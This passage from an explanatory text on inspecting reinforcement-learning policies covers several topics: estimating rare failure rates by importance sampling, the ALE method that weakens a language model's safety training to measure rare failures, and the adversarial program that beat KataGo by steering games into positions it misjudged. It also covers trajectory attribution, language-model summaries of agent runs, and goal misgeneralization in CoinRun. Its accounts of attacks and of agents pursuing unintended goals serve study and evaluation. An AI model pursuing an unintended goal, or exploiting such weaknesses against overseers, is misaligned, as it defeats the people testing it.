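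5. Run the finished agent from there. If it succeeds, draw a new set and try again.

Uesato and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks. In the first, a car drove around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. In the second, a humanoid started from a given pose and failed if it fell. They trained five agents for each task. The table gives the medians, including the median reduction across the agents.

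| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Runs to find a failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

The time savings were smaller because the predictor also needs training. For the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours on average to find a failure. The guided search took six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, so it was about 61 times faster overall.

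The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 runs. Even if its inspectors had tested it on 300,000 random runs, they would have had a 6.5% chance of seeing no failures.

A simpler method is to retry the starting conditions that caused failures in training. This often beat random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid agent, even though the agent could still fail. An agent may learn to handle the exact situations it has practised without learning to handle similar ones.

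The guided search relies on the finished agent failing in much the same way as its weaker versions. If training replaces an old fault with a new one, the predictor may lead inspectors to the wrong situations. Inspectors can reduce this risk by also running some random tests.

### From a found failure to a failure rate

The guided search found a humanoid failure in 33 runs, but this doesn't mean that the humanoid falls once in every 33 runs. The search deliberately chose difficult poses. To estimate the ordinary failure rate from such tests, inspectors can use importance sampling, as in the evaluation of the AI Clinician. Here the weights correct for differences between the test situations and the real ones, not between two policies:

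estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

For each run i, cᵢ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it did not. P(xᵢ) is the probability of the run's starting situation, xᵢ, in ordinary use, and Q(xᵢ) is its probability in the test.

Suppose 1% of the can robot's shifts have wet floors, but an inspector uses wet floors for half of 1,000 test shifts. The robot fails 20 times, always on a wet floor. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 20 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. With 1,000 ordinary shifts, the inspector would have had a 67% chance of seeing no failures.

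This estimate could still be badly wrong, because concentrating on a known danger gives inspectors more information about that danger but less about everything else. The inspector has watched only 500 dry shifts, so the failure rate could still be as high as 0.6% on the floors where the robot does nearly all its work. A single failure on a dry floor would have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 and would raise the estimate from 0.04% to about 0.24%.

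Uesato and colleagues reduced this problem by weighting their tests by the square root of the predicted failure probability. If two situations are equally common but one is predicted to be 100 times as likely to cause a failure, their method tests it only ten times as often. If the predictions are perfect, this rule gives the estimate with the lowest variance.

This method needed 750 driving runs to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. The savings are smaller than in the search for a single failure because an accurate estimate has to account for all the ways an agent can fail.

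### Newer methods for rare failures

Researchers now apply these ideas to language models, whose failures can also cluster in a few situations. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. On a problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7.

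The method begins with random versions of a problem, then repeatedly shifts the tests towards the names and numbers that appear in failures. It keeps some purely random tests so that no version is left out, and uses importance sampling to estimate the ordinary failure rate. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random testing for an equally precise estimate. In another case, the reduction was less than fourfold.

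On one problem template, two models had failure rates of 0.0254% and 0.0614%. An inspector who checked 500 answers from each would probably have seen no difference.

Unlike the search that uses weaker agents, this method needs a few failures from the model itself to guide it. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of models and templates with too few failures to measure. Uesato and colleagues had rejected the same approach because their humanoid fell so rarely.

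*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model fails by first making it less safe. Developers often give a language model extra training to reduce harmful behaviour, which changes the probabilities of the words it produces. ALE pushes those probabilities in the opposite direction until failures are common enough to measure in fewer runs. It then measures how quickly the failure rate changes and extrapolates back to the original model. It also estimates the rate separately by importance sampling.

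With about 1,000 labelled rollouts and a preliminary scan that takes little compute, ALE estimated failure rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. Direct testing can require hundreds of thousands of rollouts to measure rates that low. The experiments with ALE used versions of one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, so the method needs testing on larger ones. ALE may also miss a failure that does not become more common when the safety training is weakened.

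*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this kind of problem under-coverage. If the tests rarely include some of the ways the original model fails, the few such failures that do appear get enormous weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. If none appear, the estimate will be too low, and the inspector may have no warning.

In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) use a failure predictor to choose difficult terrain and outside forces for a robot's further training. They stress that the predictor's scores only rank situations by risk, so a score of 0.3 does not mean a 30% chance of failure. Inspectors can use such scores to choose tests, but they have to run the tests to learn the failure rate.

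*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) searches for failures by using a generative model to produce test situations and steering it towards those with higher failure scores. The paper addresses failures that require two unlikely events to coincide. For example, if a dangerous situation arises once in 1,000 runs and the agent fails in 1% of those, random testing will reveal the fault only once in 100,000 runs on average.

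A search that finds no failures may have missed the regions where they occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common search methods usually cover only part of the space of possible failures. It proposes an importance-sampling estimate with an error guarantee that holds for a limited number of samples.

### Superhuman Go programs and the worst case

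All these failure rates depend on situations arising with a fixed frequency. If an opponent who wants the policy to fail chooses the situations instead, a long record of good performance may be little evidence that the policy is safe.

KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Enthusiasts and professionals have used it since 2019. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The new program learned which moves won by playing many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could check how KataGo would respond in any position, but had no access to the network's weights.

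The opponent won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, although it was trained with only about 14% as much computing power. Human amateurs could beat it, but it beat KataGo by steering the game into unusual positions that KataGo badly misjudged. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, sometimes until just before the decisive loss. Someone who used KataGo's estimates to select critical states could therefore have missed the danger.

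Letting KataGo search more positions helped but did not solve the problem. It still lost 72% of 50 games when searching ten million positions per move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's developers responded by adding some of the troublesome positions to its training. The original opponent then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. By the formula for clean runs, KataGo's loss rate had an upper bound of about 6%, which was a reasonable conclusion about that opponent. But after further training, the opponent won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though KataGo was searching much more deeply.

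Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They found it fairly easy to protect a program against a known opponent, but each defended program still lost often to an opponent trained to beat it. The figures below are for programs that examined 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Games lost to the opponent |
|---|---|
| More training on known troublesome positions | 56% |
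| Nine rounds of training against improving opponents | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

The nine rounds of training did make attacks harder. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when the program examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually work.

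KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). But he had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's report on the second game (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026).

The weakness may also remain. A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing foolishly, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). His remarks are weaker evidence than a controlled test against a named version, but they fit what the researchers found.

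Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their result is most relevant to policies that face opponents who gain from a failure, such as a trading program whose competitors can study its behavior. A policy that controls the heating in an empty warehouse has no such opponent, so its ordinary failure rate matters more.

### When clean runs are enough

For many uses, a few hundred clean runs are good evidence. Suppose the can robot completes 500 independent shifts without a failure in the building where it will work, and the worst it can do is spill a drink. If it works 250 shifts a year, a failure rate of 0.6% would mean about three spills every two years. Its owner could reasonably start using it and keep counting spills, since waiting for 30,000 clean shifts would take 120 years.

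The same bound would be much less reassuring for a policy that chooses drug doses. At a failure rate of 0.6%, 60 of 10,000 patients would receive a dangerous dose. To decide whether they have enough runs, inspectors should therefore multiply the upper bound by the expected number of uses and consider the harm from each failure. They also need to repeat the tests when the policy or its surroundings change.

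No number of clean runs can prove a claim that a policy is perfectly safe, but one genuine failure under the promised conditions disproves it. A single failure is much weaker evidence about the failure rate. One failure in 500 runs is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.005% to 1.1%.

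## Writing an explanation of the policy from its paths

The can robot's owner can see from a failure rate how often the robot goes wrong, but not what it will do at the next blocked corridor. To predict that, people need an explanation that covers situations they haven't watched. Some researchers build one by comparing a path with its alternatives. Others retrain a policy without some of its data, or ask a language model to describe the record. Readers may find any of these explanations convincing before anyone has checked whether it helps them predict what the policy will do.

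### Comparing a path with its alternatives

The method in *Know your Trajectory* (Clifford, Jay and colleagues, 2025) automatically explains a path by describing the alternative, as a driver might explain a route by describing the traffic on the other road. It first ranks recorded paths to find one worth explaining.

HIGHLIGHTS scores a state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values. Clifford and colleagues object that this gap can be large even when the policy has several good actions, as with the car that could pass the stopped lorry on either side. They therefore multiply the gap by a second term. Of the versions they tried, the best measured how close the agent was to its goal:

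I(s) = [maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)] × |V(s) / V(goal)|

V(s) is the total future reward the agent expects from state s. A path's importance is the average of I(s) over its steps.

Suppose a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad, and the Q-value gap is 10 in every state of two short paths. On the first path, the craft descends steadily, and V rises from 20 to 50 to 100, the value at the goal. On the second, it hovers, and V stays at 20. Both paths score 10 by the gap alone. Adding the second term lowers the first path's score to about 5.7 and the second path's to 2.

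This term rewards progress, so it does not really address the objection about the lorry. An entropy-based version did measure how strongly the policy favoured one action, but it was worse at finding good landings.

The whole method has five steps:

1. Collect paths and estimate Q-values from the trained agent.
2. Calculate the importance of each step.
3. Rank the paths by average importance and, from those at the top, choose the one with the best outcome.
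4. At each state on that path, forbid the action the agent took, force a different one, and let the policy carry on from there.
5. Compare the new paths with the original on reward and length.

The test used paths collected throughout training, both good and bad. In the landing task, the new method's five top-ranked paths had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. The five chosen by the Q-value gap alone averaged 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. Every alternative to the new method's chosen path earned less reward than that path, while some alternatives to the path chosen by the Q-value gap earned more.

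These comparisons show that the chosen path was a good one, given how the policy would have continued after each change, but not why the policy took it. Two spacecraft could follow the same path under different rules, just as the two can robots recharged at the same moments for different reasons, and the alternatives could look equally bad for both. Step 3 also favours paths that turned out well, so to learn about the policy's usual choices, an inspector should repeat step 4 on paths drawn at random.

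Clifford and colleagues found that their method has less to explain when all the paths come from a fully trained agent, because most of them are nearly identical in quality. This is a serious limitation for inspectors, who usually receive a finished policy. The researchers suggest finding the few critical states within a single path and generating alternatives only from those.

### Retraining without some of the data

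Another way to explain a decision is to find the training data that led to it. Suppose the can robot learned from records of 500 past shifts and now turns left at the kitchen. Engineers could remove some of those records, retrain the robot and see whether it still turns left.

*Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* (Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea, called **trajectory attribution**, for policies that learn from a fixed collection of records. The method groups similar trajectories into clusters, trains a new policy with each cluster left out in turn, and attributes a decision to the clusters whose removal changes it. This is better evidence than a resemblance between an old shift and the current situation, because the engineers change the data and observe the effect. But it doesn't identify the rule behind a decision, so an owner who learns that 40 shifts from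 last December made the robot turn left still doesn't know what it will do at the next kitchen.

People also have to make sense of the clusters. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, a reproducibility study, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) could confirm readable patterns in the clusters only for a simple grid world. The evidence from human volunteers is also weak. Deshmukh and colleagues reported that people misidentified the influences on a decision 30% of the time, and saw this as a reason to automate the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged the original experiments too limited to support the claim that people can identify the trajectories behind a decision. Even perfect agreement between people and the method would show only that people find the attributions plausible.

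A long trajectory can contain several kinds of behaviour. If an explanation attributes an action to a whole shift of searching, waiting and recharging, the reader can't tell which part mattered. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides trajectories into shorter segments and attributes actions to those. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends attribution to agents that learn while they act. If such an agent had missed one experience, it might have acted differently next and so collected different experience from then on.

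Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, adapt attribution to policies that balance two objectives, such as speed and energy saving. The user sets the weight of each objective. For each setting, the method works as follows:

1. Run the finished policy for 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with a random action 5% of the time.
2. Cut the runs into overlapping segments of 20 steps and use a neural network to turn each segment into a list of numbers.
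3. Sort similar segments into clusters.
4. Train one copy of the policy on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
5. Compare how well the copies do on each objective.

A cluster matters to the trade-off if removing it improves one objective and worsens the other. The clearest example came from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with equal weight on both objectives:

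| Training data for the copy | Speed score | Energy-saving score |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The researchers then watched typical segments. In cluster 0 the robot took small, slow hops, which fits the finding that a copy trained without them ran faster and used more energy. (The paper's discussion section reverses this result, so readers should go by the scores.)

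TREX removes segments of the finished policy's own behaviour, not the data that policy learned from, so its findings apply directly only to the copies trained on those segments. The original form of attribution does not have this weakness, which matters because some copies were poor. In a swimming task with most of the weight on energy saving, the finished policy scored 51.3 for forward movement, but the copy trained on all the segments scored 69.8. Removing the most influential cluster lowered the score to 50.3, so the copying error (18.5) was almost as large as the effect the researchers wanted to measure (19.5).

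A small effect is also hard to interpret. When HalfCheetah's user weighted speed three times as heavily as energy saving, removing any one cluster changed each score by at most 5%. Perhaps no cluster mattered much, or several contained the same behaviour. If long strides appear in two clusters, a copy can learn them from either. Inspectors can check for this overlap by removing clusters in pairs. They can also train several copies on all the segments to see how much the scores vary by chance, although each extra copy takes more computation.

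### Asking a language model to describe the runs

Most readers would prefer a few sentences about the policy to a table of retrained copies. Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Words*, the latest version of the SySLLM paper, describe how to get them from a language model:

1. Run the policy, 50 times in simple grid tasks and five times in Crafter, a longer survival game.
2. Turn every observation and action into words, using hand-written rules. A caption might record that a locked door is ahead, a key is to the left and the agent moves forward.
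3. Give a language model, here GPT-4 Turbo, the captions along with a description of the task and instructions for the summary.
4. If the record is too long, have the model summarise parts of it and then summarise those summaries.
5. Generate several candidates, measure how far each is in meaning from their average, and keep one at a middling distance. The researchers want a summary that is neither too general nor too unusual.

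To test SySLLM's summaries, six experts, all graduate students with experience of reinforcement learning, watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. The researchers broke all the summaries into single claims. **Recall** is the share of an expert's claims that SySLLM's summary covered, and **precision** is the share of SySLLM's claims that the experts accepted. Partial matches count as half. For example, if SySLLM makes ten claims and the experts accept seven fully and two partly, its precision is 0.8.

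Mean recall rose from 0.814 in the March 2025 version of the paper to 0.840 in the latest version, and mean precision rose from 0.819 to 0.839. The increases come entirely from two new Crafter agents, since the scores for the six earlier agents have not changed.

This is good evidence that SySLLM reports much of what experts notice. But the experts did not always notice the same things, and for one agent, recall ranged from 0.50 to 0.92 depending on the expert. The experts also saw only the agents' behaviour, so a wrong guess about an agent's reasons would count as a match if the language model made it too.

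All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". The game has no action for checking, and the agent receives nearby tiles as input at every step, whether or not they affect what it does.

### Feeling informed and being able to predict

Most participants in SySLLM's user study preferred its text summaries to HIGHLIGHTS clips. Preference averaged 5.97 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference. But readers of the text were no better than viewers of the clips at matching a summary to one of three short videos. *From Actions to Words* describes the readers' performance in its introduction as equal "or better", but none of the three differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

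The participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. One had noticed an agent turning at apparently random corners and wrote, "The summary explains why." Another believed the text had revealed "strategies and code that the agent is using". The language model worked from captions, rewards and a description of the task, without access to any code, and the agent was a neural network.

Matching is also a fairly easy test, particularly when one of the three agents acts at random. Someone can recognise the agent that keeps picking up and dropping keys without knowing what it will do at the next door. A stronger test asks for predictions:

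1. Set aside states that played no part in writing the explanation, and record the policy's action in each.
2. Give one group of people the explanation. Give other groups raw clips, or only the rules of the task.
3. Show everyone the new states and ask what the policy will do, without telling them whether they were right.
4. Compare the groups with each other and with a simple guess.

The guess matters because a policy may do the same thing most of the time. If it moves forward in 70% of the test states, anyone who always answers "forward" scores 70%. The improvement over this baseline, as a share of the possible improvement, is

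skill = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A reader who gets 76% right has a skill of only 0.2. The test should also include states in which the policy does something a sensible person wouldn't expect. Otherwise readers can do well by working out what they would do themselves.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of this kind with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. An agent controlled a tank and chose which object on a map to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted its choice before seeing it. One group received no explanations. A second saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's estimates. A third saw bars showing the expected reward from each source, such as damage to enemy forts, and a fourth saw both.

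At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who had seen none. But at three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations made the least accurate predictions of any group, and the people with none made the most accurate. At one of these decisions, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. Someone without an explanation predicted this because that enemy had the least health, while someone with both explanations tried to weigh the tank's own health and other factors, and predicted wrongly.

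The descriptions may have scored well partly because of the marking scheme. Anderson and colleagues gave credit for four principles that the designers wanted the agent to follow, such as attacking enemies and maximising its score. A person could learn these principles without learning how the agent applied them to a particular map.

Explanations did help people predict one unexpected habit. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack. At all three decisions involving these tanks, people who had seen the reward bars predicted its choice more accurately than those who hadn't, though 77% of all participants were still wrong at one of them. At four of the 14 decisions, including another of these three, at least three-quarters of the group without explanations were right, so explanations had little room to improve accuracy. An average over all 14 decisions would have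 hidden these differences.

The study tested explanations taken from inside the network, so its results do not show whether summaries of paths would do better or worse. Participants also saw the agent's real choice after each prediction, so every group could learn from its behaviour, but no group showed any sign of improving.

Other studies have had encouraging but limited results. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier online study in which 120 people chose an agent's next action in the strategy game StarCraft II from a list, and a new kind of explanation did significantly better than the baselines. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) steers an agent into unfamiliar states and shows people what it does there. This helped them judge agents in one of two tasks.

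In a short paper in *ToM4AI 2025*, collected by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein choose demonstrations according to what the reader already believes about the agent's reward. Their method improved the conclusions of a simulated reader that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Real readers may not reason this way, so the method still needs a prediction test with people.

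### Keeping to what the paths contain

A language model that summarises runs has usually learned from text in which people act for reasons, and SySLLM's instructions also include the purpose of the task. The model can therefore attribute a motive to an agent even when the record shows none. One of the Crafter agents chose every action at random. SySLLM's summary correctly reported that this agent repeatedly attempted to make tools without the materials, but added that it lacked an "understanding of prerequisites" and failed to learn from its mistakes. A reader might wrongly conclude that the agent was trying to make tools and needed more training.

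Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, who evaluated language-model explanations of reinforcement learning agents in 2025, ask that an explanation represent both the agent's behaviour and the factors behind its decisions. An inspector can check the first against the record. The second requires further tests, so a summary should keep the two apart. The examples below reword claims like those in SySLLM's summaries, with invented counts:

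| Claim that goes beyond the paths | Claim that stays within them |
|---|---|
| Uses a right-wall strategy | Turned right at 38 of the 41 walls it met |
| Is aware that lava is dangerous | Did not enter lava in 50 runs |
| Opens the red door first to earn more reward | Opened the red door first in 44 of 50 runs |
| Does not understand what tools require | Tried to make a tool without the materials 120 times |

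The wording on the right is duller, but a reader can check it and see the exceptions. It helps to add the run numbers of those exceptions and the conditions of the runs. For example, if all 41 walls had open space to their right, the count is not evidence about walls without it.

The first row is based on a real ambiguity in SySLLM's description of an agent that "follows a right-wall method". One participant took this to mean that the agent always turns right when it hits a wall. But in the usual method for getting through a maze, a person keeps their right hand on the wall and turns left if the way ahead is blocked. The two readings give opposite predictions for a corner with walls ahead and to the right.

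An inspector who suspects that the agent follows a certain strategy can include it in the summary, as long as they label it as a hypothesis and give a prediction that could prove it wrong. For example, if the prediction is about which way the agent turns in a corner, the inspector could place it in one and record the turn.

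## Why the same paths fit different goals, and how changed conditions separate them

Ordinary runs may not include any situation like the corner where the two readings of "right-wall method" predict different actions. If two explanations predict the same action in every state the agent reaches, an inspector can't choose between them by watching more runs.

### Policies that leave identical records

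A policy affects the probability of a path only through its action probabilities. If two policies run in the same environment and have the same action probabilities in every state they reach, each path is equally likely under both, so observing more runs can't distinguish them. The policies may still act completely differently in states they never reach.

For this argument, the state has to include everything that either policy responds to. For the two can robots, that means the battery level and the step count, because one recharges when its battery is low and the other recharges at every third step. The robots acted the same way in every combination of the two that occurred while the battery was new, but they acted differently when the battery was low on the second step, which happened only after the battery had aged.

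An **occupancy measure** summarises how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, give the standard definition, which in slightly different notation is:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(sₜ = s)

ρ(s, a) = d(s) × π(a | s)

Here d(s) is the share of time the policy spends in state s, and ρ(s, a) is the share it spends taking action a there. As before, γ gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

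Dividing ρ(s, a) by d(s) gives the policy in the states it visits. If the can robot spends 30% of its time at the kitchen door, 24% turning left and 6% turning right, it turns left there 80% of the time. If it never visits the basement, both numbers are zero there and the ratio is undefined. Bergerault and colleagues prove the general result that two policies with the same ρ must agree in every state they visit. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) notes in a proof that a policy can take arbitrary actions in the states it doesn't visit.

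A record of places without actions reveals less. A robot circling three rooms spends a third of its time in each, whether it goes clockwise or anticlockwise. Bergerault and colleagues construct a two-player game in which two joint policies both spend a third of their time in each of three states, but one earns an average of two-thirds of a point per step and the other loses an average of one point.

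Unvisited states matter most when somebody else can push the agent into them. In another of their results, adapted from earlier work, a learned policy matches the expert's occupancy measure exactly. A player who departs from the expected moves can still exploit it, and the possible loss grows in proportion to the game's length. KataGo's opponent won in much the same way, by steering games into positions that rarely occur in normal play.

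### Why a path does not reveal a goal

People often predict what an agent will do in states its trajectories don't cover by attributing a goal to it. If the robot is trying to collect cans, it will presumably collect them in the basement too. **Inverse reinforcement learning** is the attempt to infer this goal from behaviour and express it as a reward.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that many rewards can make the same observed policy optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the extreme example of a reward that is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms others by the widest margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't show that the chosen reward is the agent's real goal.

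Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. The ambiguity is more serious when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the observed situations but different behaviour elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They offer a solution for agents that also receive a bonus for acting randomly. Such an agent picks better actions more often, so its action probabilities contain information about how much better those actions are.

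All of this assumes that the agent is good at pursuing its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy, including any biases and mistakes:

p(R) = π

An observer who sees only the policy π has to infer both R and p. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward can be paired with some planner to produce any policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the reward and always output π. They also give three odd pairs that fit every policy:

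| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | Follows the policy whatever the reward |
| One point for each action the policy would take | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| Minus one point for each action the policy would take | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer "likes cans and is good at finding them" to "dislikes cans and is bad at avoiding them". Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits contains enough information to produce the policy, and the odd pairs add only a few lines to that, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds very little.

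They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as a plausible goal or a reasonable way to pursue one. The observer cannot get these from the behaviour alone. The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. The researchers also conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex than the odd ones, and they support this with examples.

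Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so all the pairs predict the same actions everywhere. Under that assumption, an inspector who only needs to know what the robot will do does not have to choose between them. The goal matters when the inspector has seen the policy in only some states and is guessing what it will do in the rest.

People who inspect a trained policy usually also know what reward it received in training. The reward is useful evidence of the policy's goal, but the policy may have earned it by pursuing something other than that reward.

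### How one moved coin changes the odds

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. If an agent trained on this game always succeeds when the coin is at the right-hand end, it may have learned to seek the coin or just to run right.

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each run on the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(result | runs right) / P(result | seeks the coin)

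Suppose the inspector starts with even odds. While the coin is at the right-hand end, the two explanations predict identical runs, so the fraction is 1 and the odds are still even after 500 runs.

The inspector then moves the coin to a ledge halfway along. An agent that seeks the coin might still miss it with probability 0.1, because it sometimes falls on the way. An agent that runs right might miss it with probability 0.95, since it would only occasionally bump into the coin by accident. If the agent misses, the fraction is 0.95/0.1, so the odds become 9.5 to 1 in favour of running right, a probability of about 90%. If the agent gets the coin, the odds become 18 to 1 in favour of seeking it.

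The starting odds matter too. An inspector who began at 20 to 1 in favour of coin-seeking would still favour it by about 2 to 1 after one miss. After a second independent miss, the odds would be about 4.5 to 1 in favour of running right.

The calculation considers only two explanations. An agent that heads for the wall at the end of the level would also miss the coin, so the inspector would need another test to distinguish it from an agent that runs right.

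### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues actually moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Their experiments were the first demonstrations of **goal misgeneralization**, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which an agent stops doing anything useful in a new situation. An incompetent agent may cause accidents, but a competent one can do much more harm by using its skills to pursue the wrong goal.

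The researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Although the training levels varied in many other ways, the coin was always at the end, so training didn't separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

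When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent got much better at pursuing the coin in the tests, and doing this in more levels helped further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Even the agent trained without any moved coins touched the coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

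In the first maze, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A little variety in training therefore helped less here than in CoinRun.

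In a second maze experiment, another agent learned to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem). Whether this is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward was compatible with either choice.

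An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen.

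Even in training, collecting keys was an imperfect substitute for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned it partly because keys gave more frequent signs of progress. More generally, they expect agents to adopt substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal.

### Different goals in the actor and the critic

Each agent in these experiments had an *actor*, which chose the actions, and a *critic*, which helped train the actor by estimating future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent's actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

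Across 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, but the coin made no discernible difference. The critic seemed to assign high value to reaching the wall.

The researchers made the wall permeable to test whether the actor was also heading for it. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it, but this one kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

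Clips chosen by this critic's estimates could therefore have misled an inspector about what the actor would do.

### A definition based on agents and devices

Calling a failure "goal misgeneralization" implies that the agent was pursuing some goal. To make this precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ. One treats the policy as an *agent*, which pursues a reward R. The other treats it as a *device*, which follows a fixed rule d without any goal:

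p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) × η(d)

The weights η give the probability of each reward or rule before anyone sees the path. By this definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation.

The researchers tried this on a small grid. Their agents aimed for a particular square but sometimes moved at random. Their devices reacted only to the contents of the square in front of them. The paths came from a script that imitated four kinds of behaviour:

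| Behaviour | Probability that the path came from an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 0.9999 |

The definition worked as intended. Both the second and third rows describe failures, but only the second looks like the pursuit of a goal.

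This method is hard to use outside such a small example. Someone has to list the possible goals and give each a probability, and the calculation soon becomes impossible in a complex environment. The method also needs an assumption about how a goal leads to actions, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest. Here, the assumption is that the agent moves towards its goal except for random slips, so a policy that pursued a goal in a consistently biased way might not look like an agent at all.

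### Replications and newer experiments

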